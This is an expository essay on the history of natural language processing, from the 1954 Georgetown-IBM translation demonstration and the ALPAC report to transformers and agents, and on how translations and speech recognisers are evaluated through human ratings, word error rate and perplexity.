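# The history of natural language processing and its lessons for evaluating language models

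## From translating machines to chatbots: the systems and the basic terms

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that develops computer programs to handle human language, written or spoken. It is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) dates its beginning to March 1947, when Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote to the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener about translating by machine. Within a few years many American universities were studying machine translation, and over the next two decades other researchers wrote programs to transcribe speech, answer questions and hold typed conversations.

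For most of the time since, a program did only one of these jobs. Today one kind of program, the large language model, does all of them. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or word piece, and can therefore generate text. The field got there in steps, each of which changed where a program's information about language came from and how wide a range of tasks one program could do. Both changes affect testing. For example, a test that suits a program with 250 dictionary entries is of little use for one trained on a library's worth of text.

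### Rules written by hand

According to Hutchins (1981), the earliest translation programs looked up the words of a text in a dictionary, one at a time, and printed their equivalents in the original order. If a word had several possible translations, the programs printed them all. Researchers soon added rules for choosing among the equivalents and rearranging them.

The program that Georgetown University and IBM showed to the press in January 1954 had six such rules and is small enough to follow by hand. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) traces a sentence that begins with the Russian words *velichina ugla*, "magnitude of angle". The dictionary listed the stem *ugl-* with two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a numerical code that made the program check the next item. That item was the ending *-a*, whose code selected "angle". Another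 code on the ending put "of" before "angle". The program held no other information about coal or angles. A linguist had noticed the ambiguity in advance and written codes to resolve it for the sentences being translated.

As vocabularies grew, the projects needed more and more of these special arrangements, and they turned to formal grammars. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) outlines the most abstract design, a chain of components. One component analysed the forms of words, the next the structure of the sentence, and the next its meaning, which it wrote as a logical formula. The program then built a sentence in the other language from the formula. People had to write down the knowledge for every component, which was very expensive. Some rule-based systems were still useful. The US Air Force installed one, Systran, in 1970, and a Montreal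 program called Meteo translated weather reports, which are fairly predictable texts.

Question-answering programs of the same period kept the problem manageable by covering a narrow subject. In 1961 *Baseball*, by Green, Wolf and colleagues, described a program that answered English questions about one season of American League games. It looked up the words, marked off the phrases and reduced the question to a list of attributes and values. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then searched the stored games for those that matched the list, and printed the missing value. (A decade later William Woods's LUNAR did something similar for geologists asking about Moon rocks.) Questions to the baseball program could have only one clause, and could not contain "and", "or", "not" or words like "most" and "highest", so a user could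 not ask which team had won the most games. Green and colleagues fairly claimed that the program could still answer millions of meaningful questions, because teams, dates and places could be combined in so many ways.

Terry Winograd, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that could do much more within an even smaller domain. The program, SHRDLU, controlled a simulated robot arm and some toy blocks on a table. Winograd (1973) explained in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that it combined a grammar of English, routines for the meanings of words, and a component that drew deductions about the blocks, each of which could call on the others. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, and the program chose the one that fitted the positions of the blocks. It kept a record of its goals, so it could print a reason when a user asked why it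 had moved something. A user could also define a new word, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then tell the program to build one.

Other programs held conversations with no model of any subject. They searched the typed sentence for a pattern and filled in a prepared reply. A rule for "I am ...", for instance, can turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the mid-1960s, is the famous example. Winograd had it in mind when he warned that a program may succeed because its author has chosen the problem so carefully that a simple special-purpose solution will work. His own evidence for SHRDLU is open to some of the same doubt. It was a dialogue of 44 typed inputs, with comments on the features each one displayed, and it didn't show how the program would handle sentences from a stranger.

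Funding collapsed twice after disagreements over what such systems had shown. In 1966 a US government committee, ALPAC, saw no prospect of useful machine translation, and American research on it all but stopped for over a decade. Many people condemned its report as biased, and Hutchins notes that the disappointing translations had satisfied many recipients, who wanted information fast. Funding for speech recognition collapsed ten years later, when the US defence research agency, DARPA, ended a five-year programme. Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005), in *Spoken Language Communication with Machines*, write that none of the systems met the programme's goals. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the best of them may have exceeded the benchmarks, but nobody had settled the details of the testing at the start.

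### Knowledge from counted examples

Hand-written rules did worst on speech. In the 1960s, systems usually cut the sound into phonetic units, then grouped the units into words and the words into phrases. But speakers differ, and neighbouring sounds run together, so the first step often produced errors that carried into every later step.

In the mid-1970s Fred Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM recast the task as a problem in probability. Given a recording *x*, the program should find the word sequence *y* that is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

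P(*y* | *x*) ∝ P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*).

The last factor is the probability of that sound if somebody had spoken those words, which the program estimates from transcribed recordings. P(*y*) is the probability of the words themselves, whatever the sound, and researchers named this part the language model. It estimated probabilities by counting word sequences. If a collection of text contains "a cup of" 1,000 times and "a cup of tea" 200 times, the estimated probability of "tea" after "a cup of" is 200/1,000, or 0.2. "Tee" sounds the same, but its count after those words will be close to zero, so the program prints "tea". Models of this sort, called n-gram models, stored the frequencies of sequences of up to about five words.

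Around the end of the 1980s an IBM team that included Jelinek applied the method to translation, with *x* as the foreign sentence and *y* as the English one. P(*x* | *y*) had to be estimated from texts that people had already translated, which are scarce, but P(*y*) needed only English text, which was plentiful. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 workshop at which Franz Och of Google presented a chart of translation quality against the amount of text used to train the language model, up to well over a trillion words. Each doubling of the text improved quality by roughly the same amount. Academic groups kept trying to add grammar to such systems, and Google tried out the promising ideas, but its statistical translator in its final form was a lookup table of phrases. Jelinek is supposed to have remarked, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance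 improves," and researchers no longer needed to know the languages they worked on.

The systems' knowledge now came from text and recordings, and people supplied the method of counting. Each system still had a narrow range of tasks. One built from transcribed telephone calls could transcribe telephone calls, but anyone who wanted a translator had to collect translations and build another system.

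Learning from examples also required researchers to separate *training data*, the examples from which a system learns, from a *test set*, the examples they keep out of training and use only to measure the system. If they tested a translation program on its training data, a program that only stored each sentence with its translation would get a perfect score and then fail on new sentences. A similar gap appeared as early as 1952 in a Bell Laboratories machine that recognised spoken digits. It got 97 to 99 per cent of them right for a speaker to whom the engineers had adjusted it, but as few as 50 or 60 per cent without the adjustment. The machine did not learn from examples, but an evaluator who tested it only with that speaker would also have overestimated its accuracy for others.

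### Neural networks and general pretraining

An n-gram model counts "a cup of tea" and "a cup of coffee" separately, so what it has stored about one doesn't help with the other, even though tea and coffee are alike. Neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, solved this problem by representing each word as a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector or *embedding*. The numbers are set automatically during training, which tends to give words of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In word2vec, a system from 2013, the network learned to predict which words were likely to appear near a given word. "Tea" and "coffee" appear near many of the same words, so the network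 learned similar vectors for them.

Researchers first handled whole sentences with recurrent networks, which process words one at a time and carry forward a running summary. From 2014 these networks could translate with some success, particularly once they had an *attention* mechanism, which let them draw on specific words of the source sentence while producing each word of the translation. But they were hard to train, and because they processed words in sequence, computers could do little of the work in parallel.

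The *transformer*, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, removed that bottleneck. It starts with a fixed vector for each word (strictly, each *token*, which may be part of a word) and adjusts all the vectors at once, each based on the others. It repeats this through dozens of layers. The adjustment helps with sentences like one Winograd used to show what makes language hard for computers: "Mary had a little lamb, but I preferred the baked lobster." The word "had" starts with the same vector as in every other sentence, and "lobster" should move that vector towards "ate". In the original translation system, one half of the network, the encoder, processed the source sentence this way. The other half, the decoder, wrote the translation word by word. Within the translation, it could use only the words before the current one.

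The decoder half is a language model in the old sense, since it gives probabilities for the next word. From 2018 OpenAI built larger and larger decoders and trained them on large amounts of general text before choosing a particular task for them, a procedure called *pretraining*. GPT-2, in 2019, could write a plausible article from a headline. With GPT-3, in 2020, a user could enter a few sentences with their translations, then an untranslated sentence, and the model would continue with a translation. Given a few questions with their answers, the same model would answer a new question. This widened the range of tasks one system could do more than any earlier advance in the field. It also created a new difficulty for evaluators, because nobody could state exactly which tasks GPT-3 covered, as BASEBALL's builders could for the questions their program handled.

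Systems also came to fail differently. BASEBALL usually rejected a question it could not process, and SHRDLU stopped at an unknown word and printed a message saying so. A language model can always assign some probability to the next word, so unless its developers have trained it to decline, it will produce a fluent answer even when it has no basis for one. People have to check its answers to find these errors.

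### Instructions, feedback and tools

A model trained to predict text may not give helpful responses. The likely continuation of a question may be an answer, but it may also be the same question in other words. Popescu-Belis points out that all of GPT-3's training text had not been enough to solve this problem. Some developers trained models on recorded conversations, in which the text after a remark is normally a reply. OpenAI published a solution in 2022 that added human feedback. People wrote tens of thousands of instructions with suitable responses for the model to imitate. People also rated the model's own responses, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. OpenAI then used *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error, to adjust the first model towards responses with a high predicted rating. OpenAI used this method to build ChatGPT, released at the end of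 2022, and other companies soon had assistants of their own.

Researchers had long used human opinion to test these systems, and here they also used it to build them. They had already done the same with automatic scores. Saphra and colleagues note that from 2003 researchers tuned statistical translators directly on the score they would later use to judge them. This raises the score efficiently, but it also builds any flaw in the measure into the system, and a test that uses the same measure will not find that flaw.

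The most recent kind of system is the *agent*, a language model with access to tools. The model writes a command, for example to search the web, run a program or change a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, often for hundreds of rounds. Evaluators usually care less about an agent's sentences than about the outcome of its work, such as a repaired program or a correct booking.

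### Scoring one translated sentence

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an invented example. A German maintenance manual tells the technician to switch off the main switch before opening a flap. Two programs translate the instruction. Program A produces "Before opening the flap, turn off the main switch," and Program B produces "Switch on the main switch before opening the flap."

One way to judge translations is to ask a reader who knows both languages to rate each one from 1 to 5. A would get a 5 and B presumably a 1. A competent person has to rate every sentence, and do it again for every new version of the program.

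A cheaper way is to have a translator write one good version in advance: "Switch off the main switch before opening the flap." This is a *reference*, a human-made answer, translation or transcript for comparison with a system's output. The comparison needs a *metric*, a rule that turns outputs into a number. A very simple metric is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. Program A's output has nine words, and all but "turn" are in the reference. Program B's also has nine, and all but "on" are in the reference. Both score 8/9, although A's translation is good and B's is dangerous. The metric is quick, repeatable and costs nothing to run, but people have to check it against human judgement to find out whether such accidents average out over thousands of sentences. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric, which different groups use to compare their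 systems.

Both of these methods are forms of *intrinsic* evaluation, which examines the output itself. *Extrinsic* evaluation measures what the output does for somebody using it. Here an evaluator would have technicians follow the translated manual on a machine made safe for the test, and count how many cut the power before opening the flap. Program B would fail, but a clumsy translation that would have earned a 3 from the bilingual reader might pass if the technicians could still follow it. Extrinsic tests are slow and expensive, and their results depend on the technicians as well as the translation, which partly explains why the field has relied so heavily on intrinsic tests.

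In late 2026 the systems to be tested are general models that translate, answer questions, write software and work as agents, and more than a billion people use them. A single model now does jobs that once needed separate programs from separate research groups. On many of the benchmarks that were hard for the best models in 2025, the leading systems now score so close to full marks that the scores no longer separate them.

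## Human ratings of translations, from the 1966 ALPAC report to today

The oldest way to test a translation program is to have people read its output. Journalists did this in New York on 7 January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated their six-rule program. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and the machine printed English ones, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* put the story on its front page the next day. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, forecast that machines might be translating important kinds of text in several languages within "five, perhaps three, years". According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he also guessed that a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general.

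### Why chosen sentences mislead

The program translated a little over sixty sentences. Most of those Hutchins lists are about organic chemistry and are much alike, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal", "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil". About twenty were on other subjects, and reporters preferred to quote these. The linguist Paul Garvin, who worked out the rules, explained in *The Georgetown — IBM Experiment of 1954* (Garvin, 1967) that the team had taken a few translation problems, isolated the variables in each, and designed every rule to deal with one variable. The sentences and the rules therefore fitted each other. For instance, the Russian preposition *k* has many possible translations, but the dictionary listed only "to" and "for".

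The 1954 demonstration honestly showed that a computer could carry out certain operations on words, which was new at the time. But it did not show how well the program would translate a new Russian article. The printed sentences would have looked just as good whether the rules covered half of written Russian or a thousandth of it. To measure that coverage, evaluators have to sample sentences from text the builders did not have in mind and count the failures along with the successes.

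*Language and Machines* (1966), the report by ALPAC, the government committee whose verdict ended most American funding for machine translation, printed four recent systems' translations of the same article about space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another rendered the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A third left many word choices to the reader, with strings like "condition/state" and "onion/bow". Below these, the committee printed some machine-translated sentences from 1954, remarked that they were more readable than the later ones, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

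Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw in the committee's method. The later programs had to translate unprepared text, with no chance to add missing words to their dictionaries, and two of the four were still experimental prototypes. He is right that the samples are not evidence of a decline, but they are good evidence that little about translating ordinary text could have been predicted from the 1954 sentences.

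### Carroll's experiment

The committee also found that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality. One of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, tried to develop one. He described his experiment in Appendix 10 of the ALPAC report, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, and gave the details in a journal article of the same title (Carroll, 1966).

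Carroll started with six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. Three were machine translations, and the others were a published human translation, supposedly careful, and two quick ones that translators had dictated. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all, leaving out any with formulas and any that a translator had carelessly skipped. The raters saw each sentence by itself, in random order.

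He then needed separate scales for intelligibility and fidelity, because he reasoned that a translation should have both but could in principle have one without the other. To build the intelligibility scale, he sorted about 200 translated sentences from a fifth passage into nine piles, so that the steps between neighbouring piles seemed equal, and wrote a description of each pile. A rating of 9 means the sentence is "perfectly clear and intelligible", 5 means a reader gets the general idea only after considerable study but is then fairly confident of it, and 1 means no amount of study seems likely to help.

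Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. A rater first got what meaning he could from the translation, then read the original and rated how much it added. Carroll called this the original's *informativeness*, and a higher rating meant a less faithful translation. A 1 meant that the original added nothing, and a 9 that it completely changed or reversed the meaning. He had to add a 0 for cases where the translator had added helpful information that the original lacked. The invented maintenance instruction that told technicians to switch *on* the main switch would get 9 for intelligibility, because it is perfectly clear, and 9 for informativeness, because it reverses the instruction in the German manual.

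Eighteen of the raters were Harvard science students who had high verbal test scores and knew no Russian. They could not read the original, so Carroll gave them a new English translation by two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages. He had planned to use the published translation, but found questionable renderings in it when he looked closely. The other eighteen raters read Russian well and worked from the Russian text.

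Carroll prepared six sets of material. Each set contained all 144 sentences, but the translation of each sentence differed from set to set, so no rater saw the same sentence twice. Three raters from each group worked through each set. They had an hour of training, then three sessions of about ninety minutes, and they timed themselves with stopwatches. They knew that machines had produced some of the sentences, but not which ones.

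Raters who knew no Russian gave the published human translation a mean intelligibility score of 8.30, and the two quick human translations 8.21 and 7.36. They gave the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The difference between 8.30 and 8.21 could easily be chance, but every human translation scored significantly higher than every machine translation. Machine-translated sentences also took about twice as long to read and rate as human-translated ones.

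The two scales were almost perfectly inversely related, so the easier a translation was to understand, the less the original added to it. The raters who knew Russian put the translations in much the same order, but they were slower and agreed less with one another. Carroll concluded that intelligent people who did not know the source language could evaluate a scientific translation by rating how intelligible it was, without anyone checking it against the original.

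Carroll pointed out that this holds only for averages over many sentences. One Russian sentence meant "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." The published human translation was "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which the raters without Russian gave 8.33 for intelligibility and 5.67 for informativeness. A machine translation, "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", got 7.00 and 2.00. The human translation read better but was less faithful to the original than the machine's. The two ratings normally added up to about 10, but the human translation's added up to 14. Carroll advised evaluators to keep the informativeness scale as a precaution, because a total far from 10 for a translator or program meant that something was wrong with its fidelity.

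Scores also varied widely within each translation, and some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. A selection of the best dozen could have made a machine look competent. Carroll therefore recommended a fairly large random sample of sentences and at least three or four raters. For 36 sentences, each rated by three people and mixed in with sentences of varied quality, he calculated a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a mean) of about 0.17. The gap between the weakest human translation and the best machine one was 1.64 points, nearly ten times as large.

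Carroll also gave a reason for using human raters. If there were an objective measure of a translation, such as a way of counting words, developers could presumably build it into their programs, and evaluating the programs with the same measure would then be circular. Developers later built such measures into statistical translation systems by tuning them on automatic scores.

### ALPAC's case and the objections to it

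ALPAC had evidence on how well readers could use machine translations, as well as on their impressions of them. D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research had compared how well people read Russian documents in three forms: a human translation, raw output from the Air Force's translation system, and the same output after a person had corrected it, which is called *post-editing*. The differences below compare readers of the two machine versions with readers of the human translation.

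| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

ALPAC took these figures as support for its view that raw output made "slow and painful reading". Another committee could have found them fairly encouraging, because physics readers were only a tenth less accurate with the Air Force system's raw output than with a human translation, even though the same system had produced the "cages of different fabrics".

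The committee also ran a small trial of post-editing. Twenty-three people translated one excerpt from the cybernetics book and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. But the four fastest translators produced 34 per cent less when they post-edited, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more. Eight people found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. The trial's organisers called their conclusions tentative.

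The committee also compared costs. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for post-edited machine translation, against $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. Machine translation was also slow. A document spent an average of 109 days in the system, largely because of editing and production. For unedited output, the committee included the cost of readers' time, assuming from Carroll's stopwatch figures that people would need twice as long to read it. Hutchins reports that human translation was cheaper for a document with more than 20 readers, because the cost of the extra reading time grew with each reader.

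The committee defined machine translation as useful text that no person had edited, and found that there was none for general scientific writing. It also saw no need for machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and had spent some $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research. The committee recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science. It also recommended practical improvements to translation, listing better evaluation methods first.

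The ratings were only part of the case. Whether a translation is good enough depends on what the reader wants it for and what the alternative costs, which a mean rating of 5.5 does not measure. ALPAC accepted this in principle, writing that quality should be adequate to the needs of whoever asked for the translation.

Hutchins mainly objects that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, mostly for Russian documents, and ignored commerce, industry and every other language. This matters a good deal because the committee relied so heavily on a surplus of translators in its argument, and idle Russian translators in Washington had no bearing on whether Canada could use a program to translate its weather reports. He also thinks the committee overemphasized the evidence against post-editing. It quoted at length a physicist who had hated the work, though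 the results of its own trial were about even. He estimates that the United States spent closer to $12–13 million on machine translation research, because the $20 million figure included conferences, some work abroad and probably a good deal of computer equipment. Even so, he agrees that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. Some American projects continued into the 1970s, and the Georgetown project had lost its funding in 1963, before the committee first met.

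### From scores to marked errors

In the early 1990s, raters again scored Carroll's two qualities when DARPA, then called ARPA, tested a new generation of translation systems. They judged *adequacy*, how much of the content came through, by comparing the output with a professional translation. They judged *fluency*, how well the English read, from the output alone.

With any such scale, one rater's 3 may be another's 4. People find it easier to agree on which of two translations is better. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual contest that began as a workshop in 2006, therefore switched to ranking. Raters saw several systems' translations of a sentence and put them in order. But a ranking does not show how good the best system is. And if raters see only some of the systems at a time, a system that happens to be compared with strong competitors looks worse than it is, so the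 organisers need a statistical model to correct for this.

WMT's next method was *direct assessment*, in which a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. The organisers could average the scores without a statistical model, and the task was simple enough for crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. But as the systems improved, the remaining errors became harder to spot, and hurried raters could easily miss them. In 2021 a Google team led by Markus Freitag had professional translators re-evaluate output that crowd workers had scored for WMT. The professionals, who could see the whole document, ranked the systems in a substantially different order and clearly preferred the human translations.

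Freitag's translators used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater marks each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, give the usual formula:

score = 5 × (number of major errors) + (number of minor errors)

A lower score is better. Writing "switch on" for "switch off" is one major error and adds 5 points, while a clumsy but safe version with three awkward phrases gets 3. A developer can also look up which errors a system makes, which a single score of 74 does not show. This method takes the rater a lot of work. The core version of MQM has 36 subcategories, and Popov and colleagues complain that some of them overlap, for instance "Date format" and "Date/time".

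Error Span Annotation (ESA), introduced in 2024, drops the error categories. Raters mark errors as major or minor, then score the translation from 0 to 100. The scores determine the ranking of systems, and raters mark errors first partly so that they read carefully before scoring. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that WMT used professional annotators with ESA that year for all but two language pairs, which were evaluated with MQM.

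### Who the raters are

Professional annotators can be hurried too. In the WMT ratings that Popov and colleagues examined, annotators using ESA spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment, which is roughly a paragraph. Popov's team had two new groups rate English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest, produced by seven machine systems and one human source. The first group, in-house evaluators who were native Russian speakers with good English, followed nearly the same ESA procedure as WMT's raters. The second group, 13 professional translators, used a new and more detailed method called RATE, which has five grades of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

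The in-house group took about two and a half minutes per segment and the professionals more than six. WMT's raters had marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, compared with 3.34 for the in-house group and 4.66 for the professionals. The professionals caught 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, but WMT's raters had caught only 21 per cent of the errors that the professionals marked. A system from the company Unbabel ranked second of the eight with WMT's raters and fifth with the in-house group, although WMT's scores on this sample were too close together to separate seven of the eight with any confidence.

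Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter more than the method. The comparison between the two ESA groups supports this, because their instructions were so similar. The comparison with the professionals is less clear, because they were more skilled and also followed a different procedure. Most of the team works for Yandex, whose system was among the eight. It gained little from the new ratings, ranking fifth with WMT's raters, fourth with the in-house group and fifth with the professionals.

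Their separate scores for fluency and accuracy also cast doubt on Carroll's shortcut. In 1966 the more intelligible translations were also the more faithful ones, presumably because programs that garbled the meaning also garbled the English. Here the professionals ranked the human translation first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two machine systems. One of these, Claude 3.5, ranked second for accuracy but fifth for fluency. An evaluator who rated only fluency would have ranked these systems in the wrong order. These results cover only one human translation in one language pair, so they don't establish whether machines now translate as well as people.

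### Several translations at once

The newest method shows translations side by side, as earlier ranking methods did, but keeps the scores. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive ESA* that a rater who sees one translation at a time has to reread the source text for every system, and may overlook an error that a second translation would have made obvious. In their method, raters see several translations of a document together, mark the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Written descriptions explain the scale. For example, a score from 45 to 60 means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision.

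Professional translators tested the method on ten English-to-Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a person. Raters needed 77.8 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 seconds, or 31 per cent less, when they saw three. Two raters scoring the same translation differed by an average of 20 points with single translations and 17 with three. Raters were no more consistent with themselves, however. When they unknowingly scored a duplicate, their two scores differed by 9.7 points with single translations and 10.5 with three. A strong competitor on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point, too little to change most rankings. The paper recommends showing three translations at a time, and WMT adopted the method for its 2026 contest. Its organisers also planned to use the ratings as the "gold standard" for a companion contest (WMT,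 2026).

A disagreement of 17 points is still large when the best machine translation and the human one were only about two points apart on average. As in Carroll's experiment, a usable result depends on averaging over many sentences. The layout also affects the scores. All ten translations scored higher when raters saw them three at a time than when they saw them one at a time, and the weakest system's score rose from 58.0 to 64.5. Scores from different years' contests therefore can't be compared unless the conditions were the same.

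Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) note that, for this reason, people have to rate all the relevant older systems again whenever a new one appears. Carroll anticipated this problem and proposed keeping a standing collection of translated sentences, from very bad to very good, into which evaluators would shuffle the sentences of any new system. Raters would then always judge new translations alongside the same set of older ones.

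Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues try to do without a rating scale in their Last Translation Benchmark. Contributors write inputs that leading systems get wrong, and attach a rule for checking each answer. One English input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*, the usual Czech word for a nurse, which implies a woman. Under the rule, a translation with *sestra* or a similar word fails. A human or machine checker only has to look for that one mistake, and a developer can see exactly what went wrong. The first release has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Its creators acknowledge that the pass rate doesn't estimate how well a system serves a typical user. Inputs chosen because systems fail on them are not much of a guide to how those systems translate an ordinary page of text, and neither were the sentences that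 Dostert's team chose because its program could translate them.

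## Speech recognition and the rise of shared, independently scored tests

Transcripts are easier to score than translations because careful people listening to the same recording will write down almost the same words, while good translators will produce different versions of the same sentence. A program can therefore score a speech recogniser's output sensibly by comparing it with a single reference, without any raters. From the late 1980s the US government organised speech research around contests scored this way, and researchers in many other fields later copied the arrangement.

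### Word error rate

The score is the *word error rate*. A scoring program compares the recogniser's output with a transcript that a person has typed. It counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words), then divides the total by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the reference)

Suppose a caller says "show me flights from boston to denver" and the recogniser prints "show flights from austin to denver". It has deleted "me" and substituted "austin" for "boston". That makes two errors in seven words, or 28.6 per cent.

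Before it can count errors, the program has to line up two texts of different lengths. If it compared them position by position it would find six errors here, because every word after the missing "me" has moved up one place. It looks instead for the alignment with the fewest errors, working from the beginnings of the two texts. Let E(*i*, *j*) be the smallest number of errors between the first *i* words of the reference and the first *j* words of the output. Then E(*i*, *j*) is the smallest of these three numbers:

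- E(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which treats word *i* of the reference as deleted;
- E(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which treats word *j* of the output as inserted;
- E(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 if word *i* and word *j* differ.

The program fills in a table of these values, starting from E(0, 0) = 0, and the last entry is the number of errors. In the example, E(7, 6) = 2.

The rate can go above 100 per cent. A recogniser that turns "stop" into "please stop it now" has made three insertions against a one-word reference, so its rate is 300 per cent. Organisers also have to decide scoring details in advance, such as whether "25" matches "twenty-five" and whether a missing "um" counts as an error.

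Strict error counting led to at least one improvement in dictation systems. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that by the late 1990s, every word a dictation system failed to recognise counted as an error, even if it wasn't in the system's dictionary. To lower the error rate, developers had to make the systems learn new words during use, especially the names of people and places that a particular user dictated often.

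The main weakness of word error rate is that it counts all errors equally. Omitting "me" doesn't affect the caller's results, but "austin" produces flights from the wrong city. A recogniser that dropped both "show" and "me" would also score 28.6 per cent, yet the caller would get the right flights. An evaluator can avoid this problem by counting *semantic errors*, the requests a system misunderstands. However, somebody then has to define what each request means, and the definition only works for that task, whereas word error rate works for any recording with a transcript.

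### Perplexity

Word error rate tests a whole recogniser, but developers also wanted a measure for the language model inside it. In 1977 Fred Jelinek's group at IBM proposed *perplexity*. To calculate it, the developer runs the model through a text it has not seen and records, at each point, the probability it gave to the word that came next.

Take a text of four words to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. In bits, the number of halvings needed to get from 1 down to the probability, these are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The average is 2 bits per word, and the perplexity is 2², or 4. For a text of *N* words,

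perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ P(word *i* | the words before it).

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. If a model assigns zero probability to even one word in the test text, its perplexity is infinite, so the builders of n-gram models had to set aside some probability for sequences that never appeared in the training text.

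The IBM group used perplexity to measure how hard a recognition task was. A string of random digits has a perplexity of 10, regardless of who reads it aloud. If a task has a vocabulary of 1,000 words but its grammar allows only a few words at each point, its perplexity is low and the task is much easier than the vocabulary size suggests.

Perplexity remains useful for training language models because it requires only more text, not references or raters, and can detect very small improvements. Training a model to predict text mostly means adjusting its weights to lower *H*, so developers can track *H* on held-out text to see whether the model is still learning. In November 2026 OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed as an excellent sign.

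But perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model is useful. Imagine a maintenance manual of 1,000 words on which a model has a perplexity of 4. A second model is identical except at the word "off" in "switch off the main switch", where its probability is 1/16 instead of 1/2 because it now gives "on" a high probability. This adds three bits to the total, or 0.003 bits per word, and raises the perplexity from 4 to about 4.01. Perplexity can mislead even in speech recognition. A model that gets better at predicting "tea" rather than "coffee" has a lower perplexity, but this helps the recogniser little because it can already tell those words apart by their sound. Better predictions would help more with words that sound alike, such as "boston" and "austin".

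### Pierce's letter and DARPA's first programme

John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories engineer who had chaired ALPAC, thought that speech recognition research had hardly any method. In 1969 he published a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled *Whither Speech Recognition?* He wrote that the typical researcher spends a lot of money and time building an elaborate system that does very little or fails in some obscure way, and that nobody learns anything certain from it. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. He said that such projects attract funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline.

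Pierce also wrote that a machine for general dictation was impossible unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He was wrong. The dictation systems of the late 1990s had practically unlimited vocabularies, though their knowledge of language consisted mostly of counts of word sequences. His complaint about method was better founded. Researchers who each built a different machine and demonstrated it on their own sentences could not change one thing, hold the rest constant and measure the difference, as an experiment requires.

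When DARPA began its speech understanding programme in 1971, it set written targets proposed by a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell. Within five years, a system was to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a grammar suited to a restricted task. It was to make semantic errors on fewer than 10 per cent of requests and use no more than a stated amount of computing.

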